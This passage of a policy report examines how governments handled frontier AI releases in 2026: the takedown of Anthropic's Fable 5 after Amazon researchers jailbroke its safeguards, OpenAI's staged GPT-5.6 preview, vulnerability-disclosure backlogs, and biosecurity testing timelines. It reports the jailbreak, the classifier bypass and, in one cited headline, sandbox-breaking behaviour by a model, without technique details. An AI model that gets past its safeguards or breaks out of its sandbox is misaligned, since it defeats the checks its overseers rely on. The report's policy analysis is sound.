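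After the launch, Amazon researchers jailbroke Fable, meaning they found prompts that got past some of its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the problem on 11 June, and at least five other companies also called officials. The next day's events went as follows, in Eastern time.

| Time | Event | Time since the 1 pm call |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | 0 |
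| 2.30 pm | The deadline passes | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| 5.21 pm | The export-control letter arrives | 4 hours 21 minutes |
| 9.59 pm | Fable 5 stops answering through the API | 8 hours 59 minutes |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for selected US organisations | 14 days |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls | 18 days |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | 19 days |

Officials gave the 90-minute deadline by phone, and the takedown took about nine hours from the call. Axios' source at the company provided the time of the call. Willison (2026), a programmer whose script queried Fable about once a minute, recorded losing access more than four and a half hours after the letter arrived.

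The parties disagree about the hours before the letter. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. According to David Sacks, quoted by Nolan, officials asked chief executive Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he refused. Anthropic's side says that officials cited a "national security threat" on the 1 pm call but gave no details. These accounts are compatible if officials described the jailbreak but didn't explain why they thought it was so dangerous.

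They also disagree about the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a report in which the researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, the head of the security firm Luta, read the report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report's contents.

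Kessler testified that the letter was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. A US official told Axios in *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) that the government ran its own tests once the issue clearly needed attention. Neither Kessler nor the official gave results.

The government's better argument is that a jailbreak matters more when the model behind the safeguards is more capable. An official told Axios that other models didn't pose the same threat because they weren't above the level of capability that Mythos had set. On this view, the harmless demonstration was a warning that another prompt might unlock something worse. Anthropic replies that it sets its classifiers, the smaller AI systems that screen requests, to block many tasks that are probably harmless. A jailbreak can get through this safety margin without coming close to unlocking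 the dangerous abilities, and nobody had found one that unlocked them broadly. Neither side has offered much evidence on whether a small bypass makes a large one more likely.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags harmless programming requests more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own testers give little support to the claim that the original safeguards were unacceptably weak.

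Anthropic also promised the government more early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, with company engineers working alongside the government's testers. This could shorten the access and testing period, and would let officials look for jailbreaks before the public can.

### GPT-5.6, 25 June to 9 July 2026

Two weeks after the Fable letter, the government got a similar result by asking. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House cybersecurity and science policy offices had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the government approved. It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch.

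OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) confirms that the company had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities before it opened the limited preview on 26 June. OpenAI doesn't say when that briefing took place or whether officials could use the models themselves by then. The company could have told them that Sol, the strongest of the three models in the series, found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, as well as some of the building blocks of an attack. Sol did not produce a complete working attack on its own, and OpenAI placed it below the Critical level in its safety policy.

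About 20 organisations got access at first, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI sent the government names, and the government gave feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). The administration hoped that American intelligence agencies could identify threats before hostile governments got the model, according to a report relayed in TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*.

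CAISI ran further tests, and company staff met with officials. Late on 7 July, OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July, and a source confirmed to Axios that the administration had given the green light (*Scoop*, 2026). Axios reported the broad release on 9 July (*OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

The limited preview lasted 13 days. Officials cleared the model after 11 days, seven fewer than the base case allows for testing and a decision, though CAISI may have started before the preview. OpenAI also used the time for human testing of its safeguards, which it had planned to continue for two more weeks. But Altman wrote that the company had intended an open launch on 26 June, so it gave up nearly two weeks of general sales. OpenAI called the preview a short-term step and objected to making such a process the long-term default.

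### Whether this amounts to licensing

Executive Order 14409 says that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing, but this doesn't prevent officials from using other powers. In the Center for American Progress article, Adam Conner argues that the administration's actions since April amount to a licensing system. He sees the controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every later developer, and thinks OpenAI agreed to the GPT-5.6 request with that threat in mind. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay published on the day of the OpenAI preview, also describes a de facto licensing regime. It complains that nobody, including the administration, knows the requirements for approval.

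Officials' remarks support this reading. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). An official told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration. When asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler said that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's process.

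Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argued in early June that the administration could not lawfully create a mandatory permit process without a statute, and that courts would quickly stop one. The essay came out before the Fable letter, which cited a statute and imposed a licence requirement, though only for foreign access. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". He thinks Congress never designed these powers for systems the public uses through an API, and that they may conflict with free-speech protections for published code. The section the letter reportedly cited also provides for agencies to identify the technologies together, with public notice and comment. Kessler said the decision on Anthropic had no interagency review.

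A developer may struggle to challenge an order even if its legal basis is weak. The 2018 act exempts export-control decisions from most of the usual court review of agency action, leaving mainly constitutional claims. Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties in his letter, and a company with its best product offline can't easily wait for a judgment. Anthropic objected publicly but complied the same evening.

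"Licensing in practice" therefore seems a fair description for American models at about the level of Mythos, because their developers have good reason to expect trouble if they launch without approval. The description fits weaker models poorly. An ordinary licensing system would also have published standards, deadlines and a way to appeal. Officials may not have to refuse a release to prevent it. Just Security notes that the order sets no limit on how long a model can stay with trusted partners, so the government and a developer could keep it there indefinitely.

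The threat could also affect how much notice governments get. Kessler expects it to make companies come forward. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned after the Fable letter that developers might become less open with the government. Both could be right, since companies might give notice of major launches, which are hard to hide, but be slow to mention awkward test results.

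### Acting without prepared criteria

The June cases show that a government with a usable power can act within a day, but also that it can act erratically when officials haven't decided beforehand what would justify action. The administration did not object to Fable's launch, forced the model offline three days later over a jailbreak, and allowed it back after a fix to safeguards that the government's own testers reportedly already admired. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) pointed out that the letter came before the testing process that the executive order had called for ten days earlier.

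Defenders of the administration can reply that the danger couldn't wait for a procedure. The framework wasn't due until August, and Fable was available to hundreds of millions of people. They can add that a developer can restore an API model after withdrawing it, but the harm from a successful attack on a hospital can't be undone. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites Politico's reporting that officials thought Amazon's findings were enough proof of a threat and used export controls only as a last resort. Semafor reported that the government also suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the jailbreak, but the evidence for this was unclear, and Anthropic said officials never raised it with the company.

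This reply justifies the first days of the suspension better than the rest. Suppose a jailbreak has a probability p of allowing serious attacks that would cause one unit of harm per day, and keeping the model offline causes the public 0.2 units of harm per day. A suspension is worthwhile while p is above 0.2. If p is 0.3 on the first evening, officials are right to act. If tests then show that older models can do the same things, and p falls to 0.05, they should end the suspension. Anthropic claimed on 12 June that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same level of capability, and CAISI could probably have checked this within a few days. Officials may have had other evidence that kept p high, but they haven't made it public.

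The criteria for such decisions can be fairly simple. Anthropic has begun drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, based on four proposed questions: how much more the jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attack still requires, and how easily others could find the technique. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first question, which would be a reason for officials to request a fix while the model stayed online. Developers have an interest in a lenient scale, so a government would do better to set its own thresholds and test them on past cases before it needs them.

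Anthropic and the Center for American Progress both accept that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model if Congress creates and limits that power. Conner wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. A statute with such limits could still let officials act within a day. It could require them to tell the developer what the danger is and which fix would end the restriction, and to review the decision after a fixed number of days.

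## Preparing cyber defences before a release

Officials can prepare for a model that is good at hacking even if they have no power over its developer. If they or trusted partners can use the model before attackers do, they can have it look for flaws in important software and get those flaws fixed. After a flaw is found, someone has to confirm that it is real, tell the software's maintainer (the company or volunteers responsible for it), write a patch, and distribute it. The owner of each machine that runs the software then has to install the patch, and until they do, an attacker can still use the flaw against that machine.

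### How long each step takes

Finding flaws is now the quickest part of securing software. The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026) reports that a tool from the security company Chainguard, using Anthropic's Mythos, validated over a dozen flaws in one open-source project in a six-hour run. This is a vendor's claim about a single project, but Anthropic's much larger search also suggests that finding flaws is no longer the slow part.

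Confirming software flaws is slower than finding them. Anthropic passes candidate flaws in open-source software to six outside security firms, which reproduce each one, judge its severity and write a report. By 2 November 2026, the firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 candidates, according to Anthropic's public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). If they began on 7 April, when Anthropic announced the project, they reviewed about 30 a day. At that pace, the remaining candidates would take about two and a half years, excluding the 3,225 findings that Anthropic sent straight to maintainers.

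Anthropic aims to report a confirmed flaw to the software's maintainer as soon as possible. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) follows the industry's usual deadline, under which the finder publishes the flaw after 90 days if there is still no patch. A maintainer who is close to a fix can get 14 more days. If attackers are already using a critical flaw, Anthropic aims for a patch or workaround within 7 days.

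Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos had found, according to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). That average is probably too low, because it can only include flaws that already had a patch, which leaves out the slower cases. At the time, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws reported to them.

Installation times vary most. A federal directive issued in June 2026 gives US civilian agencies three days to fix the most dangerous flaws. But exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch, according to the rating firm Moody's, as reported by Infosecurity Magazine in October. The security vendor Tenable cites an annual Verizon report in which organisations fully fixed a smaller share of known exploited flaws in 2025 than in the year before, when they fixed 38 per cent. If ENISA's data are right,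 attackers need almost no time to exploit a flaw.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic has tried this sequence on a large scale. On 7 April 2026, it announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave the model only to selected organisations, under the name Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

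Many partners had already used the model for several weeks by then. Anthropic wrote that it had been in "ongoing discussions" with US officials about the model's offensive and defensive abilities, but gave no date for the first briefing, so the government's lead time cannot be calculated. CISA got the model only around 10 June, nine weeks after the announcement and about a day after Anthropic launched Fable 5, its first public model of this class. CISA therefore had no access before the public could use a comparable model, while the partners had at least 63 days.

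On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. The first group included few operators of power, water or healthcare systems, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) lists all three among the new members' industries. Each new member had to meet security requirements first. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on a typical partner's code could affect over 100 million people, and expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Techzine's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 200 organizations* cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA also received access.

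CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software up to October. More than 33,000 of the total were critical or high in severity. The partner figures come from only 33 organisations. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that over 9,300 patches had been released by October, or about one for every 14 vulnerabilities, although a single patch can fix several.

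Two sets of figures for open-source software are far enough apart in time to compare. Coopersmith copied the first set to a security mailing list in May (*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, 2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

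In May, Anthropic said the number of patches was low partly because most reports were recent, and it expected many more patches to arrive within the 90-day deadline. Some did, but even if all 629 patches had gone to flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of those 1,596 flaws would still have had no patch after 164 days, well past the deadline and its extension. Some of the 967 may have been false alarms or flaws that maintainers decided not to fix. Still, the recency of the reports can't explain most of the gap. Anthropic's other explanation, that maintainers are overloaded, looks better supported, since several had asked it to send reports more slowly.

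Other flaws have not reached the maintainers. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but maintainers had received only 1,862 of them. Somebody else had already reported some of the remaining 4,147, and Anthropic attributes much of the rest to limited capacity.

An outside count of fixed flaws is lower than Anthropic's 629. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) used the ledger in which Anthropic lists a hash (a digital fingerprint) for each finding it has reported or plans to report. He counted 202 fixed flaws in September and 217 in November, the latter according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Anthropic had added 4,613 entries in the meantime. Garrity's count may be lower because Anthropic reveals a finding's details in the ledger only when its disclosure period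 ends, so the ledger lags behind the patches. On either count, maintainers had fixed only a small fraction of the findings.

The quality of the reports is also in dispute. Anthropic's outside firms judged 94 per cent of the findings they reviewed to be real, but that figure includes flaws that others had already reported or that maintainers won't fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, received 45 reports through Glasswing. He had checked 34 by early November and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were real but of low severity. Anthropic sends some reports to maintainers without an independent check, which may be why his experience was so much worse. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objects that the company withholds the details others need to check its claims, and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

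Glasswing made some important software safer before the public got a comparable model. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. The project was least successful where volunteers had to fix the software, and a longer notice period would help them only if they also got more people to do the work.

### The clearinghouse and the patching directive

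Executive Order 14409 assigned two tasks relevant to these delays. Its text in the Federal Register gave CISA 30 days to issue binding directives that speed up the defence of civilian federal systems, and the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with other agencies and industry. The directives and the clearinghouse now exist.

The clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, opened 12 days late, on 14 July 2026, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). Its staff are supposed to stop companies from scanning for the same flaws twice, check the flaws that companies report, decide which ones matter most and help get patches out. Avoiding duplicate work could be useful, since 1,654 of the ledger's 7,349 entries were duplicates. The White House (2026) said at the launch that Gold Eagle had begun to take in and prioritise flaws from across industries, but gave no numbers.

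A senior official told reporters that the clearinghouse's administrators were still building a way to distribute details of the flaws without leaking them, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The official also urged Congress to renew the 2015 law the clearinghouse relies on, which was due to expire in September. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* reports that by September, Gold Eagle was passing details of flaws to companies through an existing platform at Carnegie Mellon University.

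Gold Eagle coordinates companies but does not order them to fix anything (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026). Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government's promises were overblown but that the clearinghouse could help organisations choose what to patch first. Gold Eagle is operating, but the government does not seem to have published how many flaws the clearinghouse has received or how many patches it has helped distribute. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it has made patching faster.

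The order promises small operators defensive tools, which can include covered frontier models. In July the government had not yet named any covered models, according to American Banker's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, so a small bank could hardly know which models to ask for.

CISA (2026) issued the directive on 10 June, eight days after the order, as Binding Operational Directive 26-04. ExecutiveGov lists the four criteria that determine how urgent a fix is: whether the machine is exposed to the public, whether attackers are known to have used the flaw, whether they can fully automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. If a flaw meets all four, an agency has three days to fix it and must also check whether anyone has already broken in. Agencies may put off fixing less dangerous flaws, which frees staff for the urgent ones.

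Agencies had 180 days to start meeting these deadlines, CyberScoop reported. That period ends on 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, set the same date for its suppliers to adopt matching rules. Since the government gave agencies six months to prepare to patch within three days, an agency that starts preparing when it first hears of a new model will not be ready by the launch, even with 90 days' notice.

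The directive doesn't bind hospitals, states or private utilities. CISA "strongly encouraged" state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure to follow it, according to AFCEA, a defence and technology association.

Sean Cairncross presented Gold Eagle as National Cyber Director. Trump has since fired him, and Kirsten Davies took over in November, according to Cybernews' *Treasury, CIA, ODNI, FBI hacked*.

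### Thirty days, week by week

Suppose a national cyber agency gets 30 days' notice of a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws. At the base-case pace, the agency would reach a decision with only 7 days left before the release, so it searches for flaws and warns operators while testing continues.

| Days | Work on software | Work with operators |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | Agree access terms, choose the software to scan, and start scanning on day 6 | Ask them to list systems reachable from the internet, install overdue patches and reserve maintenance time |
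| 8–14 | Confirm the most serious findings and report them to maintainers | Ask them to test backups, turn on detailed logs and require a second login factor |
| 15–21 | Lend engineers to maintainers and test draft patches | Send workarounds to those who can't patch quickly |
| 22–30 | Decide by day 23 whether to request a delay or a staged release, and distribute patches | Install patches within three days, watch for intrusions and list the flaws still open |

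Much of the work in the right-hand column requires no access to the model. On the first day, the agency can ask hospitals to test their backups, before anyone knows what the model will find. In the United States, officials would also need to do this work while waiting for the NSA to decide whether the model is covered.

For a flaw to be fixed everywhere by release, the agency has to report it early enough. If L is the notice period, P the time to write a patch and I the time to install it, the last useful day for a report is

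R = L − (P + I).

With 14 days for the patch and 3 for installation, R is 30 − 17 = 13. The agency starts scanning on day 6 and might confirm its first findings on day 7, which leaves seven days for reports. If its reviewers are as fast as Anthropic's outside firms, they can check about 210 findings in that time. Of the findings Mythos rated high or critical that reviewers had checked by May, 62 per cent proved that serious. At the same rate, the agency would have about 131 serious flaws to report. Maintainers had by then patched 14 per cent of the serious flaws reported to them, which suggests that fewer than 20 of the agency's 131 would be patched.

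The agency can do much better by choosing software whose owner can fix it. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security tool for businesses, its customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic credits this speed largely to businesses fixing their own code. An agency with a month to prepare should start with browsers, operating systems and cloud services, and take on volunteer projects only where it can supply engineers as well as bug reports.

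### What fits into 3, 14 and 90 days

Some machines take far longer to update than others. A browser company or cloud provider can send an update to all its users within days. A hospital has to make sure an update won't disturb equipment that patients depend on, and may have to wait for the manufacturer's approval. A water utility or factory can often stop its equipment only during planned maintenance. Mythos found a serious flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used in billions of devices. The library now has a patch, but device makers still have to build the patched version into their products, and owners then have to install it.

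The table applies the formula with 14 days for the patch. It assumes 3 days for installation where the supplier updates the software centrally and 90 days for slow installers, in line with Moody's three months. A negative number means someone would have had to report the flaw before the notice period began.

| Notice | Last day to report, central updates | Last day to report, slow installation |
|---|---|---|
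| 3 days | −14 | −101 |
| 14 days | −3 | −90 |
| 30 days | 13 | −74 |
| 90 days | 73 | −14 |

With three days' notice, agencies can install existing patches, starting with those for flaws that attackers are known to use, but nobody should count on new ones. Hospitals and utilities can disconnect equipment that doesn't need to be reachable from the internet, arrange extra staff for the launch and make sure they know whom to call. These steps don't require knowledge of a particular flaw, and three days would leave hardly any time to find one.

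Two weeks is still three days less than the average patch takes to write. A supplier that writes patches faster than average and updates its software centrally might fix its worst flaws in that time, particularly if it already has access to the model. Hospitals and industrial plants would do better to spend the time on measures that protect many systems at once. Anthropic's May update recommends safer default settings, multi-factor authentication and comprehensive logs, partly because they help even when a patch arrives late.

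Ninety days' notice matches the industry's disclosure deadline and leaves more than two months of useful reporting for centrally updated software. Hospitals and utilities also benefit because they can schedule maintenance. However, an operator that needs three months to install a patch will still not finish before the release, and would have to isolate or replace some equipment. The adaptation buffer gives the operator more time if the attackers it fears must wait for an open-weight equivalent. With 30 days' notice and a lag of 120 days, R for slow installation is 150 − 104 = 46 days.

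### Leaks, backlogs and revealing patches

Giving more organisations early access to a model raises the risk of a leak. Suppose each organisation has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking access during the project, independently of the others. With n organisations, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999^n, or about 5 per cent for 50 organisations and 18 per cent for 200. Under these assumptions, Glasswing's expansion would have more than tripled the risk.

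The severity of a leak depends on what gets out. Glasswing's partners use Mythos through Anthropic's API or a cloud provider, so a stolen login works only until somebody notices and blocks it. Stolen weights would be much worse, but partners don't need them. Developers can also vary access by need. Since October, Anthropic has offered three levels of access, and it works with the US government to vet members of the least restricted level. These measures reduce the chance of a leak per organisation. By the formula, a project with 200 members is as safe as one with 50 if the risk per member is about a quarter as high.

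A stolen list of unpatched flaws may be more dangerous than stolen access to the model, because nobody can revoke the list. Any clearinghouse that holds such a list is therefore a target. In November 2026, intruders got into some systems of the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, and the FBI and CIA also suffered breaches. FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* describes the questions that members of Congress then put to regulators. There is no public sign that anyone reached the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, which the Treasury also houses. Still, it would be safer if it kept full details of each flaw only until the maintainer had them, and sent operators workarounds rather than descriptions of the flaws.

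The backlog is a more serious objection because it has already happened. Between May and November, Anthropic reported about 21 open-source flaws a day while maintainers patched about three. Knowing about the flaws has some value, since attackers with a model like Mythos might find them too. But each false or trivial report takes time from a maintainer who could be fixing something dangerous. Anthropic now offers maintainers a scanner they can run themselves, so they can choose when to receive findings, but they have to sort the results.

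A government could limit its search for flaws to the number that maintainers can fix in time. Suppose maintainers of the most important projects can patch 50 serious flaws in the month before a release. A 51st report would do little good before the release, and the government would gain more by using criteria like CISA's to check which 50 are most exposed, or by paying for engineers to help with repairs. It should keep searching after 50 only if it expects to find a worse flaw than those already waiting to be patched.

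Patches also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what has changed. Anthropic usually waits 45 days after a patch comes out before publishing the technical details, so that users have time to install the patch. But in open-source software the changed code is public from the first day, and a capable model can help an attacker read it. So a hospital that takes three months to install a patch may be in more danger right after the patch comes out than before, when perhaps nobody outside the project knew of the flaw.

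A published patch can help attackers find the flaw it fixes, which would be a good reason to hold it back if the flaw would otherwise stay secret. But once the model is public, attackers can look for the flaw without the patch, and a delay would needlessly expose an organisation that could have installed the patch in three days. The agency can reduce the harm to slow installers by giving them a workaround first. For instance, if a hospital can disconnect a vulnerable device from the internet on day 20, the supplier can publish the patch on day 22 without giving attackers an easy way in.

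## Preparing biosecurity defences before a release

When a model finds a flaw in a browser, the browser's maker knows what to fix, but health officials would not know which disease to prepare for if a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Even if a laboratory can design a vaccine quickly, testing it on volunteers takes months.

American officials may also get less notice of such a model, because the 30-day scheme covers only cyber capabilities and early access would depend on CAISI's voluntary agreements.

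### What testers would learn

Anthropic's 2026 system cards show the kind of results officials could expect. The company uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a *known* weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts needed to develop a *novel* one.

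Anthropic treats its leading models as having CB-1 capabilities, partly as a precaution, because it finds the question hard to settle with full confidence. It has concluded that none of them crosses CB-2, but in its June system card for Mythos 5 it called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It thought the model could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team and materially raise the team's chances of success.

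These judgements depend heavily on human experts. For the September card on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had specialists rate the model's help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time, and no expert has yet given a model a 4. The model rarely had new ideas, and some of its figures were guesses. People who knew the subject tended to catch such errors, while others kept them in their work. That suggests the model is more useful to a trained biologist than to a beginner.

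The November results for Mythos 5.2 were somewhat stronger. The blogger thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the system card on two exercises in which 27 of 32 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. In one exercise, no plan has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. thezvi agrees that the model falls short of CB-2 but complains that nobody knows what score would have crossed the threshold. Officials who received such results a month before a release would have the same problem unless they had already decided which results would worry them.

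MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 finding, also points out that the finding depends on human-intensive evaluations. An exercise may last only 16 hours, but testers first have to recruit biologists and independent graders. A government could probably fit the work into two weeks if it had a standing panel, but probably not if it started recruiting on the day of the notice.

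AISI tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its November release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). This means Anthropic gave the institute access to the first Mythos model released after Washington's reported reversal in October.

### The laboratory trial of 2025

Expert ratings don't show whether a beginner could do the practical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial on this question. Over eight weeks, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked on separate tasks that together imitate producing a virus. One group had the internet, and the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

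Four of the 77 people with access to models completed the core sequence (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). This is only weak evidence that the models were useless, because so few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with models and 19 per cent without. At the rates they found, a trial of this size had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

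Other results point to a modest benefit. Of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers monitored, 21 were reached by more people in the group with models than in the group without them. The pooled estimate is that people with models were 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a credible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

The trial can't show how much the models of 2026 would help people. SecureBio and RAND later analysed the participants' transcripts and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. If wrong advice held people back, a more accurate model could help them more. Greater accuracy might still not be enough, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because they needed to see the work done.

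The trial also left out trained biologists, who may be the more worrying users. It tested separate skills rather than a whole project, and participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

Officials couldn't repeat the trial during a 30-day window. It ran for 58 days, so with the base case's figures for access and a decision,

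U = 30 − (5 + 58 + 4) = −37 days.

### How long each defence takes

Developers can change a model's safeguards quickly. In the hacking cases described earlier, they fixed known weaknesses in one to 18 days. A broad block is easier to build than a precise one. Anthropic wrote that it had prioritised the robustness and coverage of Fable 5's new classifiers to launch sooner, and would make them more precise later. Two months after the launch, it cut the number of biology blocks by about 85 per cent, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. If testers find a biological danger two weeks before a release, the developer can probably still block most of the subject, although legitimate researchers would lose access too.

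DNA-synthesis companies make genetic material to order, and many screen the sequences and the customers. Officials could alert these companies in a day. But companies told only that a more capable model is coming wouldn't know what to look for, so they could do little more than install overdue updates and check unusual customers more carefully.

A specific finding would be more useful. In October 2025, a study in *Science* reported that some protein sequences redesigned with AI could get past screening software in computer tests. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that the screening companies shipped fixes before the paper appeared. Government testers who found a similar gap with an unreleased model could also report it privately. A fix within a month seems plausible if the gap is narrow, but suppliers would still have to install it. Anthropic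 has been testing whether its models can evade DNA screening but intends to drop that test from future system cards, so officials who want the result may have to run the test themselves.

Disease surveillance takes longer to extend, because it needs laboratories, trained staff and agreements for moving samples. The best available figures measure how quickly existing systems notice an outbreak. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, compares three outbreaks in *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026). It estimates that news of the first case took three months to reach the World Health Organization in the Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016, one month for COVID-19, and less than two weeks for Bundibugyo, a rare relative of Ebola, in 2026.

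With notice of a release, existing laboratories could add shifts and examine unusual cases more closely. But they wouldn't know when an attack might come. An attacker might need a year of laboratory work, and a temporary alert would probably have ended by then.

The benchmark for vaccines is the 100 Days Mission, an international goal of having safe, effective and accessible vaccines, treatments and tests within 100 days of a pandemic threat. The Bundibugyo outbreak became an international emergency on 17 May 2026. On day 100, two vaccines specific to the virus were in Phase 1, the first stage of testing on people, and none had approval.

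Making the first doses took only a small part of that time. The Serum Institute of India produced doses for trials within two weeks of receiving the essential materials. The first volunteers received one vaccine within 12 weeks and the other within 13. CEPI had activated six research and manufacturing networks within three days of the emergency declaration, but moving samples and securing cross-border agreements still caused delays. These results also depended on more than a decade of work on related viruses, so the same effort might achieve much less in 100 days against a less familiar virus.

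The 100 days can start only once vaccine developers know the pathogen, and notice of a model doesn't identify it. In the earlier example, early access and a four-month lag before an open-weight equivalent gave officials 150 days, but all 150 could pass before they learned which vaccine to make. Treatments that work against many related viruses would help. Yet the *100 Days Mission 5th Implementation Report* (2026), from IPPS, the secretariat that tracks the mission, identifies treatments as the critical gap, with less funding and fewer candidates in development.

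| Fits into | Measure | Time | Does notice of one release help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days | Alert DNA-synthesis companies | About a day (estimate) | Slightly |
| Days | Fix a known weakness in a model's safeguards | 1 to 18 days | Yes |
| A month | Test the model and its safeguards with experts | 2 to 4 weeks (estimate) | Yes, if a panel is ready |
| A month | Update screening software for a known gap | Weeks (estimate) | Yes, if testers find the gap |
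| Years | Require every supplier to screen orders | A year or more after a law passes | No |
| Years | Extend disease surveillance | Years (estimate) | No, apart from extra shifts |
| Years | Build the capacity to make a vaccine in 100 days | Over a decade for Ebola's relatives, and still incomplete | No |

The measures in the last three rows work only if a government has already prepared them when notice arrives. A government could realise from the notice that it had neglected them, but it would be too late to prepare them for that release.

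### Screening rules in December 2026

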